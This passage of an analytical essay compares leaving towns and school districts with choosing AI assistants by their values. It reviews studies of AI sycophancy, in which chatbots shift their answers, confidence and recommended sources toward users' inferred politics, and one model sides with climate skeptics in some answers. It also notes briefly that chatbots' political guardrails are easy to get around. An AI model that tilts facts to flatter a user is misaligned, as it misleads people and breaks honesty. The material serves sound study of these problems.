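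Somin's argument is about how well people choose for themselves, so it does not address complaints about the effects on others. However, he wants poorer people to have the same freedom and, like Anderson and Shelby, favors ending restrictive zoning.

The political theorist Mark Warren defends exit as a democratic power in *Voting with Your Feet* (2011). A worker who can afford to quit can stand up to a bullying boss, and a wife who can get a divorce and support herself has more influence in her marriage. Exit protects people this way only if they have the means to leave and somewhere to go. Warren's argument therefore supports giving exit to people who are trapped much more strongly than it supports giving it to a rich suburb whose residents could already move whenever they liked.

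### The losses of outsiders

Muldoon takes a middle position in *Local Diversity and Polycentric Democracy*. He sees an advantage in dividing political authority among many towns and private clubs. Under majority rule, a minority with 30 percent of the votes may lose every time, not just 70 percent of the time. If its members can form their own town, or a club that builds the swimming pool the majority will not pay for, they get something they want without making anyone else pay.

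Muldoon first objects that few people can use this freedom. In census data, only about a fifth of Americans who wanted to move did so, and most of those who moved were young renters. The most common reason for wanting to move was a better house, and the least common was dissatisfaction with public services.

People who do move can also harm outsiders. Towns compete for the same teachers, so a rich town that raises salaries may leave a poor one with weaker teachers. If enough people leave a small town, its shops close and it can no longer pay for basic services. The remaining residents may have liked the town as it was, and their houses may now be worth too little for them to move. Muldoon thinks this may be worse than belonging to a permanent minority. A minority can at least try to persuade the majority, but people in a failing town have no vote in the places their neighbors moved to.

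Clubs can cause similar harm without anyone moving. A homeowners' association with its own pool may campaign against a public one, and its members often seek exemption from taxes for services they already buy privately. Their neighbors then lose a pool they wanted and would have helped pay for.

Muldoon objects that richer towns outbid poorer ones for things that help people get ahead, such as teachers. He says this objection does not depend on the rich owing subsidies to the poor. But the new baker also outbids the old one for customers, so to explain why teachers are different, Muldoon has to appeal to his principle that citizens should have equal real opportunities to live as they choose. His main remedy, help with moving, would also cost taxpayers money, and he admits that it could speed up the collapse of failing towns.

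### Three communities that want to separate

The case for limiting exit is strongest when a wealthy suburb secedes. Gardendale, for example, expected to get the county's high school free of debt. Nozick's argument does not cover this, because the county's other taxpayers had helped pay for the building. Young and Shelby would object to the loss of shared resources, and Anderson to the separation itself. If the suburb paid for the school, kept contributing to the county's budget and let outsiders enroll, that would mostly answer Young's objection but not Anderson's.

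A religious minority that settles together usually takes much less from others. Satmar Hasidim, members of a strictly observant Jewish movement, formed the village of Kiryas Joel in the town of Monroe, New York, in 1977. The village is poor, so it did not take a rich tax base away from its neighbors. The state later gave it a public school district to serve its disabled children, but in 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that the state had unconstitutionally favored a religious group. In 2017, voters across Monroe approved a plan to make the village part of a separate town. Many Monroe residents outside the village wanted the separation because its voters had a great deal of power in town elections.

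The harder question about a community like this is whether its own members can leave. A child who grows up speaking Yiddish and learns little English or mathematics at a private religious school has a legal right to leave but few ways to earn a living outside. Warren's argument would support requiring schools to teach what the child would need. Kukathas would reject that as interference in the community's life. Warren's view is more convincing here, because a right to leave is a poor defense of a community's rules if the community never equips its children to leave.

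A poor neighborhood that wants its own school board is usually seeking control, since leaving with only its own taxes would make it poorer. In 1967, New York City let an elected local board run schools in Ocean Hill–Brownsville, a mostly black and Puerto Rican part of Brooklyn, while the city still paid for them. In May 1968 the board ordered 19 teachers and administrators out of the district. That fall the teachers' union went on strike, closing most of the city's schools for 36 days, and the state soon ended the experiment.

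Shelby's argument supports local control with shared funding, and so does Warren's, because these parents could not easily move to another district. Anderson might worry that a separate board would let city officials ignore the neighborhood. But the teachers also had a claim, although they were outsiders, because they worked under a citywide contract and could not vote for the board that ordered them out.

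### Which remedy answers which loss

The remedies in the table leave families free to move. Some apply to groups that want to draw a new border, and others change the effects a border can have.

| Remedy | Loss it addresses | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing tax bases across a region | Unequal local budgets | Who lives near whom |
| State school funding | Unequal school budgets | Separate schools and boards |
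| Housing vouchers and help with moving | Being unable to leave | Conditions for those who stay |
| Ending restrictive zoning | Being unable to enter | Moves away from newcomers |
| Limits on secession | Loss of shared taxes, schools and votes | Families moving one at a time |
| Forums that cross borders | Less argument between communities | Local budgets |

Minnesota has the best-known program for sharing tax bases. Under a 1971 law, each town in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area contributes 40 percent of the growth in its business property tax base since that year to a regional pool. The pool then divides according to this formula:

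Town's weight = population × (average property value per person in the region / value per person in the town)

Each town's share of the pool is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose a region has only two towns, each with 10,000 people. The richer town's weight is 10,000 × 100,000/150,000, or about 6,667, and the poorer town's is 20,000, so the poorer town gets three-quarters of the pool.

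| | Richer town | Poorer town |
|---|---|---|
| Property value per person | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Growth in business property | $100 million | $20 million |
| Contribution to the pool | $40 million | $8 million |
| Receipt from the pool | $12 million | $36 million |
| Growth in tax base after sharing | $72 million | $48 million |

The richer town still gains from attracting businesses, but the gap in new tax base falls from 5:1 to 3:2. Myron Orfield, then a Minnesota legislator, reported in *Metropolitics* (1997) that the real program had reduced the gap between the richest and poorest communities from about 50:1 to about 12:1. Because this ratio compares only the two extremes, the effect on a typical town is probably smaller.

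Tax sharing did not integrate the region. In *Why Are the Twin Cities So Segregated?* (2015), Orfield and Will Stancil found that highly segregated schools had become much more common there since the 1990s, and blamed housing and school policies. Minnesota's program therefore partly answers Young's objection about unequal resources, but not Anderson's about separation. The program also counts only property, so a town with valuable factories and poor residents may receive less than it needs.

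Staying is weak evidence of consent. Vouchers address this problem, and the children who moved early in Moving to Opportunity did gain from them. Many families also need help to use a voucher. In *Creating Moves to Opportunity*, Bergman, Chetty and colleagues gave some voucher holders in the Seattle area help with finding a home, dealing with landlords and paying upfront costs. The help raised the share who moved to neighborhoods with better prospects for children from 15 to 53 percent. This suggests that many poor families want to leave but face practical barriers. Nearly half of the families who got help still went elsewhere, which is a reason to follow Shelby and not make aid depend on the destination. Shrage notes that most people who qualify for vouchers never receive one, so the larger obstacle is money.

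Governments could also make exclusion more expensive. Shrage describes Richard Rothstein's proposal to withhold the mortgage interest deduction from homeowners in exclusive white neighborhoods until those places take steps such as allowing mixed-income housing. She would also end the tax exemption of churches and other organizations that campaign against integration programs. Penalizing an organization for its political position would probably violate the First Amendment. Rothstein's proposal is easier to defend, but far fewer homeowners have claimed the deduction since a 2017 law made it less useful, so withholding it would now affect fewer people.

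A state could limit secession modestly by requiring approval from voters in the whole existing district as well as in the part that wants to leave. It could also make the new district take on its share of debts and keep contributing to regional taxes. A vote of this kind stopped St. George's school district but allowed Kiryas Joel to separate from Monroe. Requiring such a vote could also trap a poor or unpopular minority whose neighbors want its taxes or its votes, so a state would need an appeal for groups that can show the existing government has mistreated them.

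These rules do not give people on either side of a border a regular place to argue with each other. Young favored regional governments for this reason, alongside strong local participation. Voters in the Portland, Oregon, area have elected a regional council since 1979, so candidates must answer to people in many towns. The council mainly handles land use, waste and parks. It does not run schools, so families in different school districts have no shared board.

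## Choosing an AI system that shares one's values

The critics' sixth premise is that choosing an AI system for its values is like choosing a community, and affects what people hear and think in similar ways. Whether this is true depends on how similar the two choices are and on whether people consider values when choosing an AI system.

### Three routes to a congenial answer

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant whether to move her father into a nursing home. Her family has always thought that children should care for their parents at home, and the assistant recommends that she care for him there. She may have chosen this assistant because its maker built it around traditional values. She may use the same assistant as everyone else but have set it to advise her as someone from her church would. Or she may have done neither, and the answer reflects a remark about her church that the system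 stored last month.

Of the ways a person can end up with an AI system that shares her values, choosing one is the most like moving to another town. Adjusting a system to fit her values is more like Tiebout's extreme case of one person per municipality. In both cases she decided what kind of advice she wanted, so Nozick or Kukathas could defend the result as her choice. Their defense does not cover a system that adapts to her without being asked, because people can't accept or leave an arrangement they don't know about.

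*Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten language models, the kind of system behind chat assistants. Their answers shifted strongly toward a political ideology the user had stated, but shifted less in response to other facts about the user. Part of this may be sycophancy, a system's tendency to agree with the views it attributes to its user. But some people who mention their politics want answers that reflect them, and the mention alone doesn't show which people do.

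### The case for choice

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, gave the usual definition of a steerable system. A system is steerable toward a set of perspectives if its answers faithfully reflect whichever one it is told to take. They contrast this with two other ways of handling disagreement. An "Overton pluralistic" system gives all the reasonable answers at once, so it would set out the case for home care, for a nursing home and for paid help. A "distributionally pluralistic" system gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 70 percent of that population favored home care, the system would recommend it in about seven conversations out of ten.

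Sorensen and colleagues want steerable systems because a system that can only express one outlook is of little use to people who don't share it. But they note that someone has to decide which perspectives to allow, and that a system told to answer as a member of a broad group may produce a stereotype. The woman, for example, might get advice based on what most people imagine her church teaches.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, criticizes the usual way of training AI systems. Companies ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the system on the combined results. If 60 percent prefer blunt answers and 40 percent prefer careful ones, the system becomes blunt with everyone. Gârbacea argues that personalization would serve the 40 percent better without making the others worse off. Few people would claim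 that a family leaving a school district makes nobody else worse off. The argument is convincing for bluntness but less so for political views, because people vote on rules that bind their neighbors. Gârbacea acknowledges that personalization could trap people among views they already hold or help others manipulate them, and proposes safety limits that would apply to every user.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues wrote *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) in their own names, though most of them work at Google DeepMind. They think much work on AI safety assumes that rational people would agree on one ethics if they had enough time and information. They drop that assumption and ask how people can live together when they never will agree. They picture society as a quilt of communities with different norms, held together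 by courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. They conclude that AI systems should fit the community they serve, and that many separate bodies should share authority over them.

This resembles Kukathas's archipelago, but it gives more weight to the institutions that connect the islands. It also differs from letting each user choose. If a church sets the values of its members' AI assistant, a member who disagrees is in the same position as a resident who dislikes the town's rules.

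The two arguments also differ on facts. Sorensen and colleagues separate questions with a verifiable answer from questions with several reasonable ones, so neighbors with differently steered systems should still get the same answer when they ask for the unemployment rate. Leibo and colleagues think that standards of evidence depend on culture as much as other norms do. They do not assume there is any kind of question on which people will agree, so their view offers less protection for shared facts.

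### When competition helps users who disagree

A company may want things its users do not. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) give the example of a drug maker whose medical assistant recommends the maker's own products. They ask whether competition can protect users even when no company shares their interests.

In the model, each company first commits to how its system will converse. Users then try the systems, pick the one that serves them best and act on what they learn. Companies care about what users do. With personalization, a company can treat each user differently.

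The main result requires a condition called Weak Market Alignment, which has two parts. What a company wants from one user must not depend on what other users do. And each user's interests must be roughly a mix of what the various companies want from that user:

User's benefit = Σ (weight of company j × company j's gain from the user's choice) + a constant

No weight can be negative. For example, a parent choosing a school cares equally about good teaching and a short journey. One company gains when parents pick well-taught schools, and another gains when they pick nearby ones. The numbers below are invented.

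| | First company's gain | Second company's gain | Parent's benefit (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School she picks after vague answers | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| School she would pick with full information | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If both systems give vague answers, the first company can do better by informing her fully, because she will switch to its system and choose the well-taught school. Some company always has a reason to inform users better, since an average of the companies' gains can't rise unless at least one company gains. Collina and colleagues conclude that each user ends up about as well off as she would with a system designed entirely for her that knows only what every company knows.

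She loses this protection if both companies want the same thing and she does not. For example, if both earned a commission from private schools, no mix of their aims would include her wish to save money.

One system for everybody can fail even when the condition holds. Suppose each of two companies wants one of two users well informed, but wants even more to keep the other uninformed. If both users get the same answers, neither company can inform one without informing the other, so both may give useless answers. Personalization removes this problem.

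Collina and colleagues tested the condition on opinion surveys, using demographic groups to represent the users and language models to represent the companies. The condition held fairly well, and it held better as they added models. But a model's survey answers may be weak evidence of what the company that owns it wants people to buy or do.

The model also assumes that users can tell which system serves them best. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* studies a system that aims to be accurate and to please the person it advises, so it has a reason to tilt its advice toward what that person wants to believe. People who expect the tilt can correct for it but still learn less, because the answers depend less on the facts. Those who don't expect it take the system's agreement as evidence that they are right.

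Whether competition helps may therefore depend on what people are asking about. Parents eventually find out whether a school was any good, but voters rarely find out whether advice about a tax bill was sound. On political questions, people may have little to judge an answer by except how agreeable it feels.

### How this differs from choosing a neighborhood

Leaving an AI system is easy at first but gets harder with use. An assistant that has stored two years of conversations about someone's health and work can give advice that a new one can't match until the user has explained everything again. Some people have no choice, because their employer pays for one system and blocks the others.

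People can also use several assistants at once. As with news sites, having one in common reduces the separation between groups, but only if people ask it about politics.

When some users switch to another AI system, those who stay lose very little, because an assistant that loses a third of its subscribers works as well as before for the rest, unless the company fails. In Collina and colleagues' model, a newcomer with unusual interests can make existing users worse off if everyone shares one system, but not if each user has a personalized one. Richer users may still be able to afford better systems than poorer users can, but that inequality would have little to do with whether systems differ in their values.

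Other people can't easily see which AI system someone chooses. Anyone can read a town's ordinances, and the Census Bureau counts who lives there. But conversations with an assistant are private, so outsiders can't object to its answers. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) adds that companies disclose little about how they use feedback.

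People can use an AI system in private, which also gives some of them access to ideas they wouldn't find where they live. A teenager in a strict religious village who has a phone could ask an outside assistant about subjects her school leaves out, and hear what people elsewhere think even if she can't afford to leave.

People who choose a neighborhood change it by living and voting there. Users change an AI system only if the company trains it on their ratings or conversations, and Törnberg and colleagues use a simulation to show how this could make systems with different audiences more different from each other. In Hirschman's terms, AI users have plenty of exit but hardly any voice, because they can leave or press a rating button but have no equivalent of a town meeting, where residents who dislike a change can object together.

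### Systems with a political reputation

People can sort by politics when choosing an AI system only if the systems differ politically, or if people believe they do. Some companies now advertise a political difference. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test of seven chatbots, two of them overtly political, on quizzes that place people on a partisan scale. Chatbots that had appeared on conservative social media sites were dividing the market, but they performed unevenly. Among the mainstream systems, only Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

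Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots, but test results differ on where it stands. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other system tested, though some of its answers contained only left-leaning arguments. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43 percent and presented both sides in the rest. PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* reports that the researcher De Bie compared the values in models' answers and found that Grok tended toward conservative nationalism and Google's Gemini toward progressive values.

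Yet Grok came out as the most left-wing model when the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to judge answers to contentious political questions. Hall reports this in *AI's Political Architecture*, a post in his newsletter, Free Systems, about the major models released by late summer 2025. The tests used different versions of Grok, and ordinary readers may notice different things from researchers who count arguments. Still, a conservative who picks Grok for its reputation may get less agreement than he expects.

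He may also become more moderate. According to Hvylya's *Grok Nudges Right, GPT Nudges Left*, the *Financial Times* journalist John Burn-Murdoch compared AI systems with tens of thousands of real survey responses. Grok pushed people toward the center-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pushed them toward the center-left. Even Grok was a moderating influence on hardline conservatives. This is the opposite of group polarization, but the comparison covered systems with their ordinary settings, and a user can ask for something more partisan. The Brookings testers found that most chatbots' guardrails against taking political sides were easy to get around.

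### Whether people choose by politics

Democrats and Republicans use AI about equally once other differences between them are accounted for. In *The Politics of AI*, 30.1 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans reported using it frequently in the first quarter of 2026. The gap was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for education, and it reversed when they also compared people in the same occupations and industries. These figures measure how much people use AI, not which system they use.

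Törnberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which Michael Heseltine and colleagues showed 1,884 Americans answers from four AI systems to test which system they would choose. Participants saw either brand names or neutral labels, and started with either political or general-knowledge questions. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties' choices was 10.3 percentage points at first and 19.9 points in a later task that paid people for accurate answers.

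Payment should have narrowed the gap if people thought they were giving up accuracy for a system that shared their values. The gap grew instead, so they may have believed that this system was more accurate. But the paid task came later, so the gap could also have grown because people had more experience with the answers.

Overall, 71 percent of participants in the experiment returned to a system they had chosen before, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. Figures that Törnberg and colleagues derive from the experiment imply that the rate was about 77 percent with brand names and 65 percent with neutral labels. Brand names therefore increased loyalty, but most of it remained without them. Reputation matters in other settings too. *@Grok Is This True?* found that reactions to Grok's fact-checks on social media split by party when people knew the source, while reactions to fact-checks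 by its rival Perplexity did not.

A 20-point gap between the parties in their use of an AI system can produce little segregation. Suppose 40 percent of Republicans and 20 percent of Democrats choose Grok, the shares are reversed for Claude, and 20 percent of each party choose each of the other two systems. If the parties are equal in size, the isolation index is 6.7 points, close to Gentzkow and Shapiro's 7.5 for online news and far below their 30.3 for trusted friends. However, the index does not measure personalization.

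People also trust an assistant more when it shares their opinion. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people in Britain chat for a few minutes with a version of GPT-5 instructed to argue for or against a position, such as higher taxes on the rich or quotas for women in leadership. Participants found the assistant more competent, warm and trustworthy when it agreed with them. The effect was modest, with shared opinion accounting for about 6 to 8 percent of the differences in trust. Matching personalities did not help, and introverts trusted an introverted assistant less than extroverts did.

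Participants also rated the assistant as more persuasive when it agreed with them, but they changed their minds more after talking to one that disagreed. Only 3 percent started at the end of the scale, so a lack of room to become more extreme doesn't explain the difference. Someone who picks the assistant that seems most trustworthy and persuasive may therefore avoid the one most likely to change their mind.

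Westwood, Grimmer and Hall collected about 180,000 judgments from 10,007 Americans, who compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Respondents, including many Democrats, thought that nearly all the models leaned left. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), when the researchers told the models to take a neutral stance, people saw the answers as more neutral and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models.

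Republicans may prefer neutral answers because those are closer to their views than left-leaning ones. Democrats are a better test of whether people want neutrality, since a neutral answer is further from their views. Hall writes in Free Systems that partisans of both parties did not want an echo chamber. But that finding rests on what people said they would like to use, whereas participants in Heseltine's experiment had to choose.

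The two kinds of result may still be compatible. Eder and colleagues gave participants an assistant that either agreed or disagreed with them, and did not test a neutral one. Someone who dislikes an assistant that argues against her may be content with one that takes no side. If most people are like that, they would have little reason to sort unless they thought the leading systems were biased.

### Neutral systems or a choice of perspectives

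The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, worries that people will seek out AI systems that reinforce their beliefs, and recommends that these systems stay neutral on lawful differences in values. Neutrality is also a single rule for everyone, and somebody has to decide what counts as neutral. Hall told Stanford's business school that separate systems for different political views would lower the stakes, because no company would seem to be dictating values to everybody. He also asked whether an AI that people chose for its values is good for them if it only tells them what they already believe.

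Hall's own proposal, in Free Systems' *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, combines the two. He built a simple web app in which a user asks a political question, first gets a neutral answer, and can then pick from a menu of ideological perspectives. Everybody would start from the same answer, and the system would not have to guess anyone's politics. People might learn to skip the neutral answer and read only their own side, but they would at least know which side they were reading.

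## Whether AI systems would come to give their users different facts

Two neighbors whose assistants give them opposite advice about a tax cut can still have a useful argument. That is much harder if one has been told that the last tax cut lowered unemployment and the other that it raised unemployment. AI users could come to believe different facts in two ways. Separate systems might start to give different facts because different people use them, or a single system might answer each user differently.

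### How users could pull systems apart

Törnberg and colleagues describe a "centrifugal alignment spiral", in which AI assistants can move apart politically without any company intending it. Suppose conservatives slightly prefer one assistant and liberals another. Each company trains its assistant on its own users' ratings, so the first assistant moves a little to the right and the second a little to the left. The difference is now easier to notice, so more people choose by politics, and the next round of ratings is more one-sided.

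The spiral can happen only if people sort by politics, their feedback changes a system's answers beyond the questions they rated, and users notice the change and choose accordingly. Heseltine's participants did sort by politics to some extent, but nobody has directly tested whether users notice such changes and choose accordingly.

To test the effect of feedback, Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of the same model. One learned from a simulated audience of 90 percent Democrats and 10 percent Republicans, and the other from the reverse. For each of 500 opinion survey questions, the model wrote eight answers. Each simulated user preferred the answer most popular with their party in real surveys and rejected the least popular. The researchers then gave both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely.

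| Model | New questions on which the two copies gave different answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

These are averages of five runs. In every run, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that Democrats favored more. When the researchers left a whole subject, such as economic policy, out of the training, the Qwen copies still differed on about 40 percent of the questions about it. The effect spread to new subjects less consistently in the other two models.

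The test exaggerates what happens now. If two assistants were equally popular, a 20-point gap between the parties would give them audiences split 60 to 40, rather than 90 to 10 as in the test. The simulated Democrats also all voted for their party's favorite answer, whereas real Democrats disagree with each other. With gentler training, the copies differed on only 3 to 4 percent of the questions. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since the researchers did not train two copies on the same audience. The questions came from opinion surveys, so the test does not show that a model trained by conservatives would misreport, for example, how many people receive welfare.

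### When the spiral grows and when it dies out

The researchers simulated the whole spiral with 5,000 users and four AI models. Each model has a political position between −1 (left) and +1 (right), which changes after every round of feedback:

New position = old position + η × (audience's average position − old position) − λ × old position

Here η is how strongly the model responds to its audience, and λ, called regularization, is how strongly its developers pull it back to a neutral baseline of 0. Users cluster around −0.4 and +0.4, so an audience split 90 to 10 averages 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.32 on its own side of the center. The model stops moving when the two pulls cancel out:

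η × (0.32 − position) = λ × position, so position = 0.32 × η / (η + λ)

The table shows where two models with opposite audiences end up.

| Feedback | η | λ | Final positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| From each model's own audience | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.27 and +0.27 |
| From each model's own audience, with stronger regularization | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.16 and +0.16 |
| From all users, pooled | 0.05 | 0.01 | Both near 0 |

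Stronger regularization narrows the gap, but only pooling closes it.

This calculation keeps the audiences fixed, whereas in the spiral they depend on how far apart the models already are. A simplified version has only two models, equally far from the center, and users who are all at exactly −0.4 or +0.4. Then:

Audience's average position = 0.4 × tanh(α × model's position)

α is how strongly people respond to a political difference between models. tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and levels off at 1 when x is large.

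Suppose the models start at −0.05 and +0.05, with η at 0.05 and λ at 0.01. If α is 4, each audience averages about 0.08 on its own side of zero, which pulls its model toward 0.066. The models move apart and settle at about −0.26 and +0.26, with audiences split roughly 89 to 11. If α is 2, each audience averages about 0.04, which pulls its model toward 0.033, so the gap between the models shrinks to zero. The models move apart only if α is above 3.

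Törnberg and colleagues estimated α from Heseltine's experiment. The 10.3-point gap between the parties' first choices implies an α of 1.0 or 2.1, depending on how different the systems seemed to participants. The later 19.9-point gap implies 2.0 or 4.0. Only the highest estimate is above 3, and the main simulation uses 4. People's habit of returning to the same system could start the spiral in borderline cases, but under these estimates the spiral is possible, not the most likely outcome.

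### Pooling feedback

The researchers also tested pooling on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, by replacing more and more of each copy's feedback with feedback from the general population.

| Share of feedback from the general population | New questions on which the two copies gave different answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The decline is roughly proportional, as the update rule predicts. The remaining 3.8 percent is probably due to chance, because with full pooling both copies drew their feedback from the same population. But the researchers ran each condition only once, so the exact figures are weak evidence about larger models.

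Pooling would also be hard to arrange. A company that attracts mostly conservatives would have mostly conservative feedback to pool unless its rivals shared theirs, and they have commercial reasons not to. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference data and independent audits, perhaps with government help. They point out that someone would have to decide whose preferences count in the pool and when to protect a minority from the majority.

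Pooling feedback would also undo what defenders of exit want, because someone who picks an assistant for its traditional values wants it to differ from the others. A compromise would be to pool it only on questions with verifiable answers and let systems differ on the rest, but people disagree about which questions those are. Whether a tax cut lowered unemployment is a factual question, yet economists may argue over the answer for years.

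### One system with different answers

Even if everyone used the same system, they could get different answers because of sycophancy. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a system trained on their preferences learns to agree.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six leading models 500 survey questions on which the parties differ most. Some versions opened with a short sentence describing the person asking as a conservative Republican or a progressive Democrat. They then compared the models' answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans.

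| Person asking | Questions on which the model's answers were closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| No identity given | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

By Törnberg and Schimmel's main measure, the models' answers shifted about eight times as far for the Republican as for the Democrat. One reason is that the answers had little room left to move toward Democrats. Another may be that the models already treated an unidentified person as left-leaning. When the researchers asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democrats' favorite 75 percent of the time. These self-reports may not reflect how a model arrives at its answers. Still, when tests find that a chatbot leans left, part of the reason may be that it treats the tester as left-leaning.

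Few people introduce themselves this way in ordinary use. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 longer conversations with six systems. A scripted user gradually revealed an opinion on a topic, then asked a direct question about it and pressed twice for a clear answer. When the user later asked each system to guess the user's politics, all six generally guessed correctly.

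One topic was whether pineapple belongs on pizza, where a company loses nothing by agreeing with the user. All six systems moved toward the user's taste. They can therefore adapt to a user, so any restraint on politics comes from how their developers built them.

The table shows the results for abortion, a contested question, and climate change, a settled one. Timoneda scored climate answers from 0 to 10, where 10 matches the scientific consensus that humans are causing serious warming.

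| System | Abortion: replies that took no position | Climate: average score of answers to strong skeptics | Climate: average score of answers to people who strongly accept the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 9.98 | 10.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 9.82 | 9.94 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | 9.47 | 10.00 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 6.78 | 8.35 |

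On abortion, GPT-5.5 usually answered, and its answers shifted with the user's politics. On a scale where 10 means legal in all cases, its answers averaged 8.4 with strongly liberal users and 4.8 with strongly conservative ones. Claude took a position on 35 percent of questions from strongly conservative users and 3 percent of questions from everyone else. Grok's few answers to strongly conservative users averaged close to 0, while those to strongly liberal users averaged about 4.

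The systems adapted their answers to users' views much less on factual questions than on matters of opinion. On climate change, four systems gave skeptics and believers practically the same answer, and all six condemned Nazism even when the user sympathized with it. Timoneda counts five systems as holding firm on settled questions, but Gemma only partly fits that description. It took a position in only a little over half of its replies to climate skeptics, so many skeptics never got a clear statement of the evidence. Grok usually accepted that humans are warming the planet but played down how serious the warming is, and in roughly a quarter of its answers to skeptics it took their side outright.

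*AI Pandering* (2026) had AI-generated users with different, unstated political outlooks talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. Both systems recommended different news sources and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on the user. They moved toward the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations.

The two studies partly measure different things. A system can give everyone the same conclusion about vaccines and still express more doubt when talking to a skeptic. It can also recommend news sources that will make the skeptic more doubtful later. Timoneda's scores would largely miss both effects. The scores also show that results can change from one version of a system to the next. Grok 3 followed both liberal and conservative users on abortion, while Grok 4.3 followed only conservatives. If refusals are counted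 as neutral answers, the two versions have similar averages (5.10 and 4.72), so the averages alone would hardly show the change.

### What flattering advice does to beliefs

Different answers affect shared facts only if people believe them. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, uses a model to predict that some people will believe an adviser that tries to please them.

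Suppose a tax bill could cost the average family up to $1,000 a year, and a user who likes the bill asks about the cost. The system might call it "small" whether the true figure is $100 or $400. A user who expects flattery knows that "small" could mean $400, but she can't tell which figure is true. A user who doesn't expect it may conclude that the bill costs about $100, while an opponent of the bill who gets an answer tilted the other way may conclude that it costs $700. In the model, such users become more polarized about the facts, even though they asked the same system the same question.

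Egorov and Sonin also find that well-informed people get more informative and less tilted advice, so the people who know least are the most exposed to distortion. The distortion matters most when people's political preferences conflict with their beliefs. For example, an answer that plays down the danger of climate change would please a man who dislikes fuel taxes but thinks climate change is dangerous, and it would change his mind. The same answer would have little effect on a man who already thought the danger was small. If this is right, sycophancy creates new errors more than it reinforces existing ones.

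Experiments so far have found less harm than the model allows for. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI system. The system was sycophantic, offering 63 percent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet the conversations brought the final choices of people who had leaned opposite ways 0.22 standard deviations closer together. They also made people more accurate in tasks with a correct answer.

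The likely reason is that even a one-sided adviser mentions things people had not thought of. Making the system more sycophantic shrank the benefit, but choices ended up no further apart than without any conversation. Users also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, which weakens the worry that companies will profit by increasingly flattering people. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had expected the conversations to push people further apart.

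However, few of these decisions touched on party loyalty, and each conversation was about a single task. The study also recorded only which way people leaned, not their wishes and beliefs separately, so it can't test Egorov and Sonin's claim about conflicts between the two. Conlon and Schwardmann cite another experiment on four highly polarized political issues, in which ordinary models didn't change people's attitudes but models made to flatter or disagree sometimes did.

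A British study, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), had people research topics such as immigration and climate change with either an AI system or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to about the same extent. In a further experiment, a version of GPT-4o instructed to support users' existing beliefs did no worse than the ordinary version at increasing their political knowledge.

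Luettgau and colleagues also found that about 13 percent of eligible British voters had used AI to look up political information shortly before the 2024 election. The experiments used models from that period in short sessions and did not include systems known for a strong political slant. They are good evidence that a sycophantic tone need not reduce factual accuracy in a single conversation, but they provide little evidence about the effects of relying on one assistant for years.

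### When people ask AI to check a claim

Users of the social network X can publicly ask an AI system whether a post is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand analyzed 1.67 million such requests made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans, and users who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats.

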